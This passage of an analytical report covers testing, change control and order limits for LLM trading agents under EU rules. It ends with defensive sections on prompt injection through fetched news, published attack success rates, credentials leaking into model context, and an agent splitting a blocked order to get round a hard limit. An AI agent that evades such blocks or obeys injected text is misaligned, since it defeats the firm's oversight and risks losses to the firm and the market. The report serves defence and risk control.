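Using a second language model to grade an agent's test runs is risky. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, Xue (2026) asked two models to find planted rule violations in records of agents' actions. The model that was better at finding both violations in records with two also reported violations in 98 of 100 records that had none. The firm could use such a model to select runs for a person to read, but it should also have people check a random sample of the runs the model passed.

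The 3/*n* rule assumes that the runs are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose the firm reaches 1,000 runs by testing 50 news stories 20 times each. If the agent misreads certain stories every time and others never, the firm has in effect tested only 50 cases. The bound is then 3/50, or 6%, which would allow 12 errors a day.

Runs from the same day are not fully independent either, because they share the same market and much of the same news. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. A margin of error normally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so their sample was equivalent to about a sixth as many independent positions. If an agent's errors were correlated to the same degree, 1,000 runs would count as about 160, and the bound would rise to nearly four errors a day.

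Reusing tests causes a similar problem. If the firm edits the agent's instructions after each failure and repeats the same tests until the agent passes, the final result partly reflects how well the instructions fit those tests. The firm should keep some tests unseen until the end.

The tester must also count how often the agent trades, because an agent that does nothing makes few visible errors. In Xue's experiments, one model made no trades in 358 of 360 replays. A tester would learn little about how such a model handles orders, even from a long series of error-free runs.

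A firm can reduce the number of runs by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose, for illustration, that only two of the example agent's 200 daily decisions involve conflicting reports about a company, and that the firm has good reason to think serious errors occur only there. The agent then makes about 504 such decisions a year, and 1,512 clean runs of them would lower the bound to one error a year. This smaller number of runs is enough only if the firm is right about where the errors occur.

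### What live-trading benchmarks can show

Live benchmarks avoid contamination by letting agents trade as events happen. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models on live data from stock and other markets and found that high scores on ordinary language-model tests did not translate into good trading. GPT-4.1 earned the best return on shares but lost more than 30% on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The firm should therefore not assume that an agent tested on one kind of asset will behave well on another.

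*When Agents Trade* (2025) introduces a continuous benchmark that runs the same agent designs on several models, which helps separate the effect of the model from that of the surrounding program. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another benchmark, in which agents have traded US shares and funds every hour since 19 November 2025, each starting with $10,000 of simulated money.

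Nobody can rerun a live test to check the result, because each trading day happens only once. A model released next year cannot be tested in the same market. Luck also matters a great deal over short periods. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points.

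Wang also estimated each agent's alpha, the return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. But the standard error for a year-long run was typically about 7.2 percentage points a year. At that precision, an agent with a true advantage of 3 points a year would have to trade for about 23 years to demonstrate it, so a few good months in a live benchmark are very weak evidence of skill.

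Live records are more informative about behaviour. Barton and colleagues followed agents that traded cryptocurrency and other contracts from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. The agents typically took positions five times as large as the money behind them, in calm and volatile markets alike. The share of positions that ended in forced closure rose from 0.7% in the calmest conditions to 4.3% in the most volatile. A tester checking decisions one at a time would probably have missed this pattern, because each position would have looked normal.

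The size of those positions depended heavily on a risk setting that users chose. The example firm would have its own settings, instructions and tools, so it could use another company's live results with the same model to learn which faults to look for, but not to estimate how often they would occur in its own agent.

### A workable test programme

The firm should first freeze the version it intends to launch, including everything around the model that affects its orders. It should also write down which errors it considers serious and the bound it will accept before it sees any results.

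The first tests use data from after the training cut-off. Suppose the model's training data end in June 2026 and the firm starts testing in December. It has about 105 trading days of data, enough for 21,000 decisions at the agent's normal pace. The firm could run them all once, then choose 100 situations in which a mistake would be costly and run each 150 times, for another 15,000 runs. (These figures are invented.) The next tests expose the agent to altered news, outdated notes, failed tools and hidden instructions.

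Recent data may contain no crash, so the firm also has to test the agent in an invented one. ESMA describes scenario analysis as one kind of testing that firms must do. In a simulated market, software simulates other traders and prices respond to the agent's orders, unlike in a simple replay of past data. The firm can write fictional news about the invented event, which cannot have appeared in the model's training data. The simulator's weakness is that its builders have to guess how other traders would react.

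The tester should measure how quickly the agent sells as well as how much it loses. Wang's agents held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February 2020 and 14% at its low on 23 March. By the end of June they were back up to only 42%. Article 5 requires the firm to consider whether its algorithm would contribute to disorder, so the firm needs to know before launch if the agent tends to sell in a crash, even though such selling is legal and sometimes prudent.

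The firm can test the effect of slow or partial execution more cheaply by recording the agent's replies and replaying them without calling the model again. Xue did this in a simulated market and found that harsher execution reduced returns by about a tenth. The method cannot show how the agent would have reacted to the worse prices, so it only supplements the simulated market.

Shadow trading comes next. The agent receives live news and prices, but its order tool only records the orders it would have sent. This avoids contamination, gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested and exposes the agent to text that no tester thought of. It is also slow. The example agent makes 12,000 decisions in 60 trading days, and even if they were all independent and free of serious errors, the upper bound would still be about 13 serious errors a year. The firm also can't measure how the orders would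 affect prices, because they never reach the market.

The last stage is live trading under the tight limits that Article 8 requires. The agent now has to handle rejected and partly filled orders, and notes about trades that actually happened. The firm should compare the agent's live orders with those from shadow trading, and decide in advance which differences would return the agent to shadow trading. If the firm waits until a fault appears, a trading desk with a profitable agent will have an incentive to excuse the fault.

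## Deciding which changes need a new test

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that the firm tested, and the agent will keep changing. Staff will edit the agent's instructions, the supplier will eventually withdraw the model, and the agent adds to its own notes every day. The firm needs a rule for deciding which changes require a new test, and a way to detect changes that nobody at the firm made.

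### What counts as a material change

RTS 6 places several duties on firms that make a material change, but it does not define the term. Under Article 5(7), the firm must record when each material change to its trading software happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Under Article 11, a person designated by senior management must review a proposed material change before it reaches the live environment, and a bigger change needs a deeper review. The firm must also have procedures for telling the traders in charge of the algorithm and the compliance and risk management functions about any change in how its systems work. A "substantial update" needs the same formal authorisation as a first launch.

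ESMA treats material changes and substantial updates as the same thing in its February 2026 briefing. It defines them as changes that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of a firm's algorithms, systems or strategies, and says firms must test after each one. It suggests that firms consider retesting after changes to:

- the logic that sets price, timing or quantity
- order types, order splitting or routing
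- the instruments, venues or asset classes traded
- risk thresholds, alerts or the kill function
- outside suppliers, data feeds, trading systems or market access
- machine-learning components, including by retraining them.

ESMA also warns, twice, that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

The words "may alter" are very broad for an LLM agent, because even a reworded sentence in its instructions may alter a trading order. Repeating the whole launch programme after every edit would be impractical. Article 11 allows the depth of review to vary, so a sensible firm would run a short standard test after every edit and save the full programme for larger changes.

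Article 11 is harder to apply to the supplier's changes. It covers "proposed" changes, which the firm can review in advance, but a supplier can alter a hosted model's behaviour without proposing anything to its customers.

### Applying the rules to each part of the agent

In the table, "short test" means running a fixed set of scenarios and comparing the orders with earlier ones. "Full retest" means repeating the tests from before launch.

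| Part of the agent | Who can change it | Would the firm know? | New test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The firm, by choosing another; the supplier, by withdrawing it | Yes, if the firm names a fixed version | Full retest |
| Systems that run the model | The supplier | Often not | Short test at regular intervals |
| Standing instructions (the prompt) | The firm | Yes | Short test after every edit; full retest for a new aim or wider limits |
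| Tool descriptions | The firm, or the vendor of an outside tool | Not always, for a vendor's tool | As for the instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Publishers and data vendors | Yes for a new vendor; often not for a change in a vendor's selection | Full retest for a new vendor; none for new articles |
| Stored notes (memory) | The agent | Only if the firm checks | Short test at regular intervals |
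| Sampling and effort settings | The firm, within the supplier's options | Yes, unless it relies on defaults | Short test after every change |
| Safety filters | The supplier | Sometimes | Short test at regular intervals |

To keep the model version fixed, the firm must avoid aliases, which are names that point to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it through several versions of its model (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026, *Silent Updates*).

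A fixed model version can still behave differently from one month to the next. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update a model's weights (the numbers set in training) under an existing name. But it can change surrounding systems, such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Faults can cause larger differences, and InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of 31 August 2025.

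The firm controls its own instructions, but it can't tell which edits matter by reading them. It might, for example, class a limit on the length of the agent's messages as a matter of style. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to its programming agent's instructions in April 2026, which limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. The line passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set then showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it.

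Tool descriptions need the same care as instructions because the model uses them to choose which tool to call. If a vendor can rewrite the description of its news tool, the firm should keep its own copy and have its code reject any other wording.

A new news story is an input, like a new price, and needs no test. A new data vendor is on ESMA's list. A change in how an existing vendor's search ranks articles falls between these two cases, and it could alter the agent's trading without the firm being told. If the agent also reads the firm's own research notes, staff can steer it by editing them, so the firm should treat those edits like edits to the agent's instructions.

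Suppliers can also force a firm to change its settings. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. A firm that had tested its agent at a temperature of zero would have to retest it without that setting before moving to the new version. A supplier can also change the defaults for other settings, so a firm should set every value explicitly. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming agent, then restored it in April after users complained.

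Safety filters can change which model makes a decision. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the filters on two of its models check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. Depending on the subject, they either block a flagged request or pass it to a weaker model. A filing from a vaccine maker might set off the biology filter. Customers who connect their own software get the weaker model only if they have opted in. Otherwise they receive a technically successful reply with a code showing that the model stopped. The example firm should either stay opted out and have its software treat a stopped reply as "no trade", or opt in and test the weaker model as a second version of the agent. A test of blocked requests can also go out of date when a filter changes, as the biology filter for Claude Fable 5 did in August 2026.

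### Memory changes behaviour without a software release

At 200 decisions a day, the example agent could write 4,000 notes in 20 trading days. Nobody changes any code, so there is no release to review and nothing to log as a software change.

A firm can treat a note such as "sold 1,000 on Tuesday" as data, since nobody retests a conventional algorithm when it stores a new price. But a note such as "sold too early after the last forecast cut, wait a day next time" works like an edit to the instructions, because the agent may apply that lesson to every later forecast cut. On ESMA's definition, such a note is a material change if it may alter the agent's behaviour. ESMA's warning about small changes also applies to memory, since each note may make little difference on its own.

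The simplest remedy is to separate facts from lessons in the agent's notes. The firm's own code can record trades and dates in fixed fields, while a person approves any general lesson before the agent can use it. The agent will learn more slowly, but somebody will have reviewed each new rule it trades by. Deleting every note after a set period, such as 30 days, also limits how much can build up.

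Removing part of an agent's memory can be as disruptive as adding to it. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its programming agent to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the agent clear its reasoning at every later step as well, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. A firm that always tests its agent with fresh notes could miss a similar bug.

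The firm should save a copy of the notes each evening. Once a week, it can run its fixed scenarios with both the notes it approved at launch and the current ones, keeping everything else the same. If the orders differ by more than usual, the notes are the likely cause, and the firm can restore an earlier copy.

### Measuring whether the agent has changed

Suppose the firm runs the agent on a fixed set of 500 scenarios, each with recorded news, prices and holdings, before and after an update. In this invented example, the old version trades in 120 scenarios and the new version in 155. The agent can decide differently on the same input, so the firm needs to know whether chance could explain the increase. It starts by comparing the two versions' decisions in each scenario.

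| | New version trades | New version does not trade |
|---|---|---|
| Old version trades | 95 | 25 |
| Old version does not trade | 60 | 320 |

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 85 scenarios in which the decision switched. If the update had no effect, a switch towards trading would be as likely as a switch away from it. The test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

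z = (60 − 25) / √(60 + 25) = 35 / 9.22 ≈ 3.8

Statisticians commonly treat a z above 1.96 or below -1.96 as significant. Chance alone would produce a value as extreme as 3.8 less than once in a thousand comparisons. If the firm ignored the pairing and compared 120 out of 500 with 155 out of 500 as separate samples, z would be only about 2.5.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) uses a version of this test to check whether a model has lost accuracy after engineers make it cheaper to run. In one example, accuracy fell by 0.79% after some of the model's working data was compressed, and the test clearly distinguished this drop from noise. That version checks only for deterioration, but a trading firm should check for changes in both directions, because an agent that stops selling when it should sell is also faulty. The paper also recommends dropping examples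 whose results are unlikely to switch, since these add cost but no information. The firm should still keep scenarios in which any trade would be a serious error, even if the agent has never traded in them.

A z of 3.8 does not prove that the update caused the shift. Kübler and colleagues note that results often switch even when nobody has changed the model, so the firm also needs a baseline of several runs of the unchanged version on different days. If two of these runs differ in 70 scenarios, with 37 switches towards trading and 33 away, z is only 0.5, and the imbalance seen after the update is not present in the baseline. But if the unchanged version sometimes gains or loses 30 trades from one day to the next, perhaps because of the supplier's servers, a gain of 35 is weak evidence that the update had an effect.

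The baseline also reveals changes that McNemar's test doesn't detect. If the new version started trading in 100 of the 500 scenarios and stopped trading in another 100, z would be zero, even though 200 decisions had changed. The normal figure is 70, so this is clearly a different agent. The test also doesn't account for what the agent trades, so the firm should compare the direction and size of its orders too.

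The firm still has to decide whether a real shift matters. If the scenarios are typical of the agent's work, the update raises its trading from 24% to 31% of decisions, or from 48 to 62 orders a day. At €50,000 each, that is €700,000 of extra orders a day. The extra trades might all be sensible, but the person who authorised the launch approved a less active agent and should decide whether to approve the updated one.

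A small shift can pass the test. With 85 switches, the firm could not distinguish 10 extra trades from chance (z ≈ 1.1). Five successive updates that each added 10 trades could all pass, leaving the agent making 50 more trades than the version the firm authorised. The firm can catch this build-up, which ESMA warns about, by comparing every new version with the authorised one as well as the previous one. If 85 scenarios had switched since the launch, 50 extra trades would give a z of 5.4. The firm should keep the full results of its original runs, because it may not be able to repeat them after the supplier withdraws the model.

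The firm can run the scenarios before releasing its own changes and block an update if the results are poor, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes. It can detect a supplier's silent changes only after they happen. Running 500 scenarios costs €100 at the hypothetical €0.20 a run used for the launch tests, so a weekly check would cost about €5,200 a year.

Firms can run cheaper probes between full tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes in 29 services. The method compares the probabilities a model assigns to possible next pieces of text, so it works only where the supplier discloses them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's output. It uses inputs for which the model is nearly balanced between two answers,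 so even a tiny change to the model noticeably alters how often each answer appears. A probe shows only that something has changed, so the firm then has to run its scenarios to find out whether the change affects trading.

### What the firm must get from its supplier

Under Article 4 of RTS 6, a firm that buys or outsources software used in algorithmic trading remains fully responsible and must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet its duties. This rule covers a hosted model even if the model is not itself a trading algorithm.

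ESMA expects the contract to divide tasks such as testing, monitoring and record keeping. The firm must have continuing access to information about how the outsourced algorithm works and performs, including test documents and records. It must also be able to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. The example firm can easily meet this last requirement because its own code stands between the model and the market.

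Information is much harder to get. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models. Most published extensive safety documents, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one it had evaluated. Six restricted benchmarking or competitive use in their terms, in ways that could discourage outside testing. A trading firm should therefore get written permission for its scenario tests. If a firm cannot meet a technical requirement itself, ESMA lets it rely on a supplier's contractual commitment that the system complies with the law, but a supplier of general-purpose models would probably refuse to give one.

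The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, adds rules for all outside technology services that financial firms use. A firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and each contract must describe the service, its expected quality and the termination rights. Stricter terms apply if the service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or compliance. The firm then needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, a tested plan for leaving, and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. A firm might reasonably classify the model as non-critical if it could stop its agent tomorrow with little harm, but not if it ran most of its trading through the agent.

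For critical services, DORA also requires the contract to make the supplier report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. Ordinary service levels measure things like availability and speed. A new safety filter that made the agent sell less often would affect neither, so the supplier would have no duty to report it unless the contract separately required it. The firm should ask for advance notice of changes to filters, routing and default settings, and prompt reports of any faults that altered outputs.

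DORA does not apply in the UK, where firms follow British rules on outsourcing and operational resilience. ESMA's briefing does not bind these firms either, but CMS suggests they may find it helpful because the underlying rules are similar.

### What model suppliers offer

OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that snapshots lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". This assurance is broader than Anthropic's, which covers the model but allows for small differences caused by the systems around it. Neither company gives customers a way to verify its assurance.

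Notice periods differ more. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, and gave 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026. It also publishes earliest retirement dates, usually a year after release. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run.

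Anthropic's 60-day notice covers about 42 trading days, but the example launch programme includes 60 trading days of shadow trading, which would take 12 weeks. A firm that waited for the notice would run out of time before it finished testing the replacement, so it should start testing a likely successor as soon as the supplier releases one.

Providers sometimes withdraw a model without notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that on 12 June the government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers that day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July. No contract could have kept the service running, and the order was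 aimed at customers such as EU firms. Switching the agent to another model that evening would have put an untested algorithm into the market. A firm therefore needs either a second model that has already passed its tests or staff who can manage the agent's holdings by hand.

### Running an open-weight model instead

A firm can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The firm can store the weights, check that they have not changed and use them for as long as it likes. No supplier can retire the model or alter its filters. This is a large advantage under Articles 5(7) and 11, because every change starts with somebody at the firm.

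The firm takes on the supplier's engineering work in return. Kübler and colleagues explain that a model's answers can also depend on the hardware and software that run it. A new type of processor or an update to that software therefore needs at least the short test, as does compressing the model to save money. The firm also knows no more about the model's training than the developer has published.

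A firm that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company loses much of the benefit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reported 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to hosted open-weight models. When the researchers asked two hosts about suspected changes, both declined to give details, and one said it made changes regularly. Abraham and Bucknall also found that hosts did not fully disclose when they compressed the models they served.

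If an open-weight model passes the same tests as a hosted one, the firm would do better to run the open-weight model on its own computers, even if the hosted model earns slightly more. If only the hosted model passes, the firm has to budget for weekly checks and a full retest about once a year.

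## Limiting an agent's orders and shutting it down

Tests before launch cannot rule out rare errors, so RTS 6 also requires an investment firm to check every order automatically before it reaches a trading venue. These pre-trade controls suit an LLM agent better than most of the regulation because they depend only on what the order contains. But they do not cover the agent's other actions. Cancelling an agent's orders also does not stop it from sending more.

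### The controls in Article 15

Article 15 of RTS 6 describes the controls but leaves the firm to set the limits. The table applies these controls to the example agent, with invented limits.

| Control | What the firm's system does | Limit for the example agent | A fault it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders priced outside a set range | 3% either side of the market price | Offering the lift manufacturer's shares at €5 instead of €50 |
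| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth an unusually large amount | €250,000 | An extra zero on a €50,000 order |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for an unusually large number of shares | 40,000 shares | Ordering 50,000 shares of a €4 stock instead of €50,000 worth |
| Message limit | Stops an excessive number of new orders, changes and cancellations | 20 messages a minute | A loop that keeps amending the same order |
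| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | 20 orders a day in the same share and direction | Repeating a sale because the order tool failed to register the confirmation |
| Market and credit risk limits | Block orders that would exceed the firm's own risk thresholds | €1 million of orders a day in each share | Building up a large position through many ordinary orders |

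The price collar must limit how far the agent can move the price over a period, as well as the price of each order. If the firm compared each order only with the latest price, the agent could sell five times, each time lowering the price by 2.5%. Every order would pass a 3% collar, but the price would fall by almost 12% (0.975⁵ ≈ 0.88). The firm must also count each order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order. Otherwise, ten orders sent in quick succession could each pass a limit that they exceed together.

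The throttle counts how many times the firm has applied a strategy, which is hard to define for an agent that reasons afresh each time. Counting orders in the same share and direction avoids this problem. ESMA allows a firm to omit a control that is not relevant to its trading if it justifies the omission in its annual self-assessment, and one of its examples is omitting the throttle for a strategy with no pre-set repetition. A firm could make that argument for an LLM agent, but this would be unwise because Knight Capital's losses came from software that was never meant to repeat its orders.

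Risk limits must reflect, among other things, the firm's capital, its experience with algorithmic trading and its reliance on outside vendors. A firm launching its first agent on a hosted model has little experience and relies heavily on a vendor, so it should start with low limits.

Like the American size check, these controls examine the order rather than the reasoning behind it, so they work the same way for any model. This holds only if the order tool accepts numbers in fixed fields. If the firm's code had to extract the quantity from a sentence the model wrote, the check would depend on the code interpreting that sentence correctly.

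*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic agent designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven of the designs had released code, but none of that code enforced a position or loss limit outside the model. The releases also contain no code for sending orders, so a firm that connects one to a broker has to add the controls itself. The best place for them is the last point before orders leave the firm. In its 2025 review of ten firms, the FCA found that many ran their checks on an internal server, so an order that failed a check could not get past the firm's own gateway.

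### How the limits work together

Suppose the example agent misreads a news report as a takeover offer and keeps buying shares in the lift manufacturer, each time at the €250,000 cap. The cap limits only the size of each order, so ten orders would buy €2.5 million of shares. A cumulative limit of €1 million would block the fifth order. If the firm had only the cap and a throttle of 20 orders, the agent could buy €5 million of shares before the system disabled it.

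The throttle is more useful against small orders. At €10,000 each, 100 orders would fit within the cumulative limit, but the throttle would stop the agent after 20 orders, worth €200,000 in total. The firm needs both the throttle and the cumulative limit, and the cumulative limit should count purchases and sales separately. If it counted only the net position, an agent that repeatedly bought and sold the same shares would never reach it.

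An execution algorithm can also leave a gap when it splits a large "parent" order into small "child" orders, because each child may be well within the cap. ESMA expects firms to limit the value or volume of both parent and child orders, and to check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent. This check would catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

An LLM agent can split a trade without creating a parent order. If it decides to buy €1 million of shares and requests four orders of €250,000, the only record of the total may be in its reasoning. The firm could require the agent to state the total first, but the agent might state the wrong total or then order a different amount. It is safer to treat all of a day's orders in the same share and direction as one parent order, as the €1 million limit does.

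### Hard and soft blocks at Citigroup

ESMA says that firms must have hard blocks, which stop an order and which the trader cannot override. It also strongly recommends setting soft blocks, which warn the trader but allow an override, at lower thresholds. Traders must not be able to get around a hard block by changing its settings, splitting the order or simply getting another person's consent. Changing the limit requires a thorough review involving the risk management and compliance functions.

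Article 15(6) allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances. The permission must be temporary and apply to a specific trade. The risk management function must verify it, and a designated person must authorise it.

An error at Citigroup's London trading firm shows the risk of relying too heavily on soft blocks. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. Because a price feed was unavailable, the system had used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

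The system then showed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 of these were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. A final pop-up showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

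Citigroup's execution system rejected another $7 billion and began selling the remaining $189 billion, which it was set to spread over the day. Further controls suspended $163 billion of orders while the system was trading. The trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled everything at 09:10, 14 minutes after the pop-up. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad European index had fallen by just over 4% in five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

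Citigroup's controls were only part of the reason it sold just 0.3% of the mistaken basket. Orders worth $24.6 billion could still have traded when the trader cancelled them. They had not traded mainly because the algorithm was spreading them over the day.

According to the FCA, the most important missing control was a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The London system had a hard block of $2 billion on each stock, but a basket of 349 stocks could total up to $698 billion and still pass. Citigroup later cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit on the basket. The basket limit would have stopped this error, though it is about 69 times the value of the basket the trader intended.

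Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had loosened this control's threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the error. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. The example agent's firm should test the whole path from the model's request to the venue, including what happens when a price is missing.

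### When an agent reads the warning

If the order tool sent soft warnings to the example agent, the model would be reviewing its own order. Its context would still contain the misread news story and its earlier reasoning, so it might well confirm the order for the same mistaken reasons. ESMA recommends making traders take an active step to override a soft block, such as entering the order again. This gives a person time to notice an extra zero, but a model can repeat every field, including the wrong one, in seconds.

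The firm should instead hold the order and send the warning to the person in charge of the agent. In a hypothetical case where the soft block is at €100,000 and 2% of the agent's 200 daily orders exceed it, that person would receive four warnings a day, few enough to check each one against the news story. If they received 50, they might start approving them automatically, as the Citigroup trader did. An order that nobody approves within a set time should lapse. The agent may also see the warning, as long as it can only reduce or withdraw the order in response.

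Hard blocks can also fail if the agent treats them as ordinary tool errors, because agents often respond to a failed request by trying another way. If the example agent's €400,000 order came back with the message "rejected: above €250,000", the model might request two orders of €200,000. ESMA says a trader must not be able to do this. The model may not be trying to evade the rule, since splitting a large order is normal trading practice. After a hard block, the firm's code should refuse further orders from the agent in that share until a person has reviewed what happened.

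### Setting limits for an unpredictable signal

ESMA expects firms to support their limits with quantitative data. They should also consider the effect of the "full range" of signals their trading systems may act on, including any from generative AI or other non-deterministic technology.

A developer can often calculate the largest order a fixed rule will produce. For the example agent, the firm could look at orders from shadow trading, but the largest order in 60 days may not be the largest the agent will ever request. Any order that the controls allow is possible, so the firm should start from the loss it could bear and work back to the limits.

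With a limit of €1 million a day in each of 40 shares, the agent could send €40 million of orders in one direction. If the prices then moved 2% against it, the firm would lose €800,000. Adding a limit of €12 million across all the shares would reduce that loss to €240,000, and would still leave room for the agent's usual €10 million of daily orders. (All these limits and price moves are invented.)

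Tighter limits also stop legitimate trades. Wang and Saxena measured this in a simulated market, using an automatic halt that froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall in price. With 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model, the halt was triggered an average of 0.6 times per calm hour. A looser threshold reduced this to 0.2 times.

ESMA expects firms to record how often each control stops an order and to use those figures when reviewing the limits. If the example agent usually hits one hard block a month and then hits five in a week, the limits may be too tight for current prices, or the agent may have changed. The firm should find the cause before raising the limits, and any temporary increase should have an end date.

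### Exposure across accounts, and actions that are not orders

A limit on one account does not restrict what the agent does through another. If the example agent traded the lift manufacturer's shares through three accounts, each with its own €1 million limit, it could buy €3 million of them. Spreading the orders over several venues or brokers has the same effect if separate systems check them. Article 15 requires limits, where appropriate, on exposure to individual shares and for the firm as a whole, and Article 17 requires the firm to be able to calculate its outstanding exposure in real time. The firm should therefore add up the agent's orders across every account and venue before sending the next one.

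The firm should also limit how much of its money the agent can put into one share. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested trading agents on a month of past US market data, interfering with one part of the system at a time. Small faults in an agent's news, stored notes or account records could lead to highly concentrated positions and large losses. Even without a fault, one agent's largest position grew from 39% to 80% of its portfolio when it was given genuine news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps never put more than 19% into one share, even when it received false news. These results come from a single month, but they are a good reason for a position limit that does not depend on the agent's judgement.

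The system that enforces such a limit should take holdings and prices from the broker and the venue rather than from the agent's notes. Otherwise, an error in the notes could disable the limit as well as mislead the agent.

Article 15 covers only orders, but an agent can cause losses in other ways. Suppose the example agent could edit the portfolio database and mistakenly changed the firm's €400,000 holding in the lift manufacturer to €4 million. The rule invented for this example allows the sale of no more than a quarter of a holding on a single report. If the firm's code took the holding from that database, the rule would permit a sale of €1 million instead of €100,000. The agent could also wrongly tell a colleague that a trade had gone through, and the colleague might then trade on that information. With a payment tool, the agent could transfer €200,000 out of the firm, and no pre-trade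 control would apply. The firm has to control these actions by deciding which tools the agent gets.

### Access rights and hostile text

Article 18 of RTS 6 requires a firm to protect its systems from attack and to manage who has access to them. The firm must be able to identify everyone with critical access rights, keep their number small and monitor what they do. It must also simulate cyber-attacks every year and promptly report material security breaches to its regulator.

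Like the Market Access Rule, the article refers only to people. If the example agent used a trader's login, the firm's records would show the agent's actions as the trader's. The agent should have its own identity, with a separate credential (a password or digital key) for each tool. The firm could then withdraw the agent's access to orders without cutting off its access to the news service or locking out an employee.

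These credentials should stay out of the text the model receives. Wang and Saxena found an agent whose data tool could send the model an error message containing the access key when a download failed. They also found two designs that ran model-written code on the user's computer without isolating it. Such an agent may be able to reach passwords or settings that its official tools don't expose.

Ordinary access controls do not address prompt injection, in which someone puts wording into a document or message that the model may treat as an instruction. The attacker does not have to break into the firm's systems, because the agent will fetch the text itself. The model receives the firm's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, and nobody has found a fully reliable way to make it follow only the firm's instructions. In one benchmark cited by Wang and Saxena, such attacks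 succeeded in 11% to 30% of cases against three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Newer models may resist better, but a firm should assume that some attacks will succeed.

False news can mislead an agent without containing any instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will miss it. The firm's code can require a second, independent source before the agent makes a large trade on a news report. This is only a partial defence, because one outlet may have copied the other.

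The most dependable remedy is to restrict what a misled agent can do. The firm can list the permitted tools and have its code refuse everything else. The table shows a possible list for the example agent.

| Tool | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| News and filings | Reading from named suppliers | Other websites; searches that contain the firm's confidential data |
| Portfolio database | Reading current holdings | Any change to the records |
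| Internal messages | Reading and posting in one channel, with each post labelled as the agent's | Messages to anyone else |
| Orders | Placing and cancelling its own orders in the 40 shares, within the limits | Changing the limits or cancelling anyone else's orders |

The firm can also divide the work between two agents. One reads the news but cannot place orders, and passes on only a few fixed fields, such as the company, the type of event and the source. The other can place orders but never sees the original text. An instruction hidden in a news story would then be unlikely to reach the agent that trades, although a false fact still could. Wang and Saxena recommend separating permission to read from permission to trade in this way, and requiring a second approval for large or urgent orders.

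The pre-trade limits must be stored where the agent cannot change them. They should be on a separate system, under credentials that neither the agent nor its developers have. If the agent can edit files on the computer that checks its orders, its limits are not hard blocks.

### Stopping the agent as well as its orders

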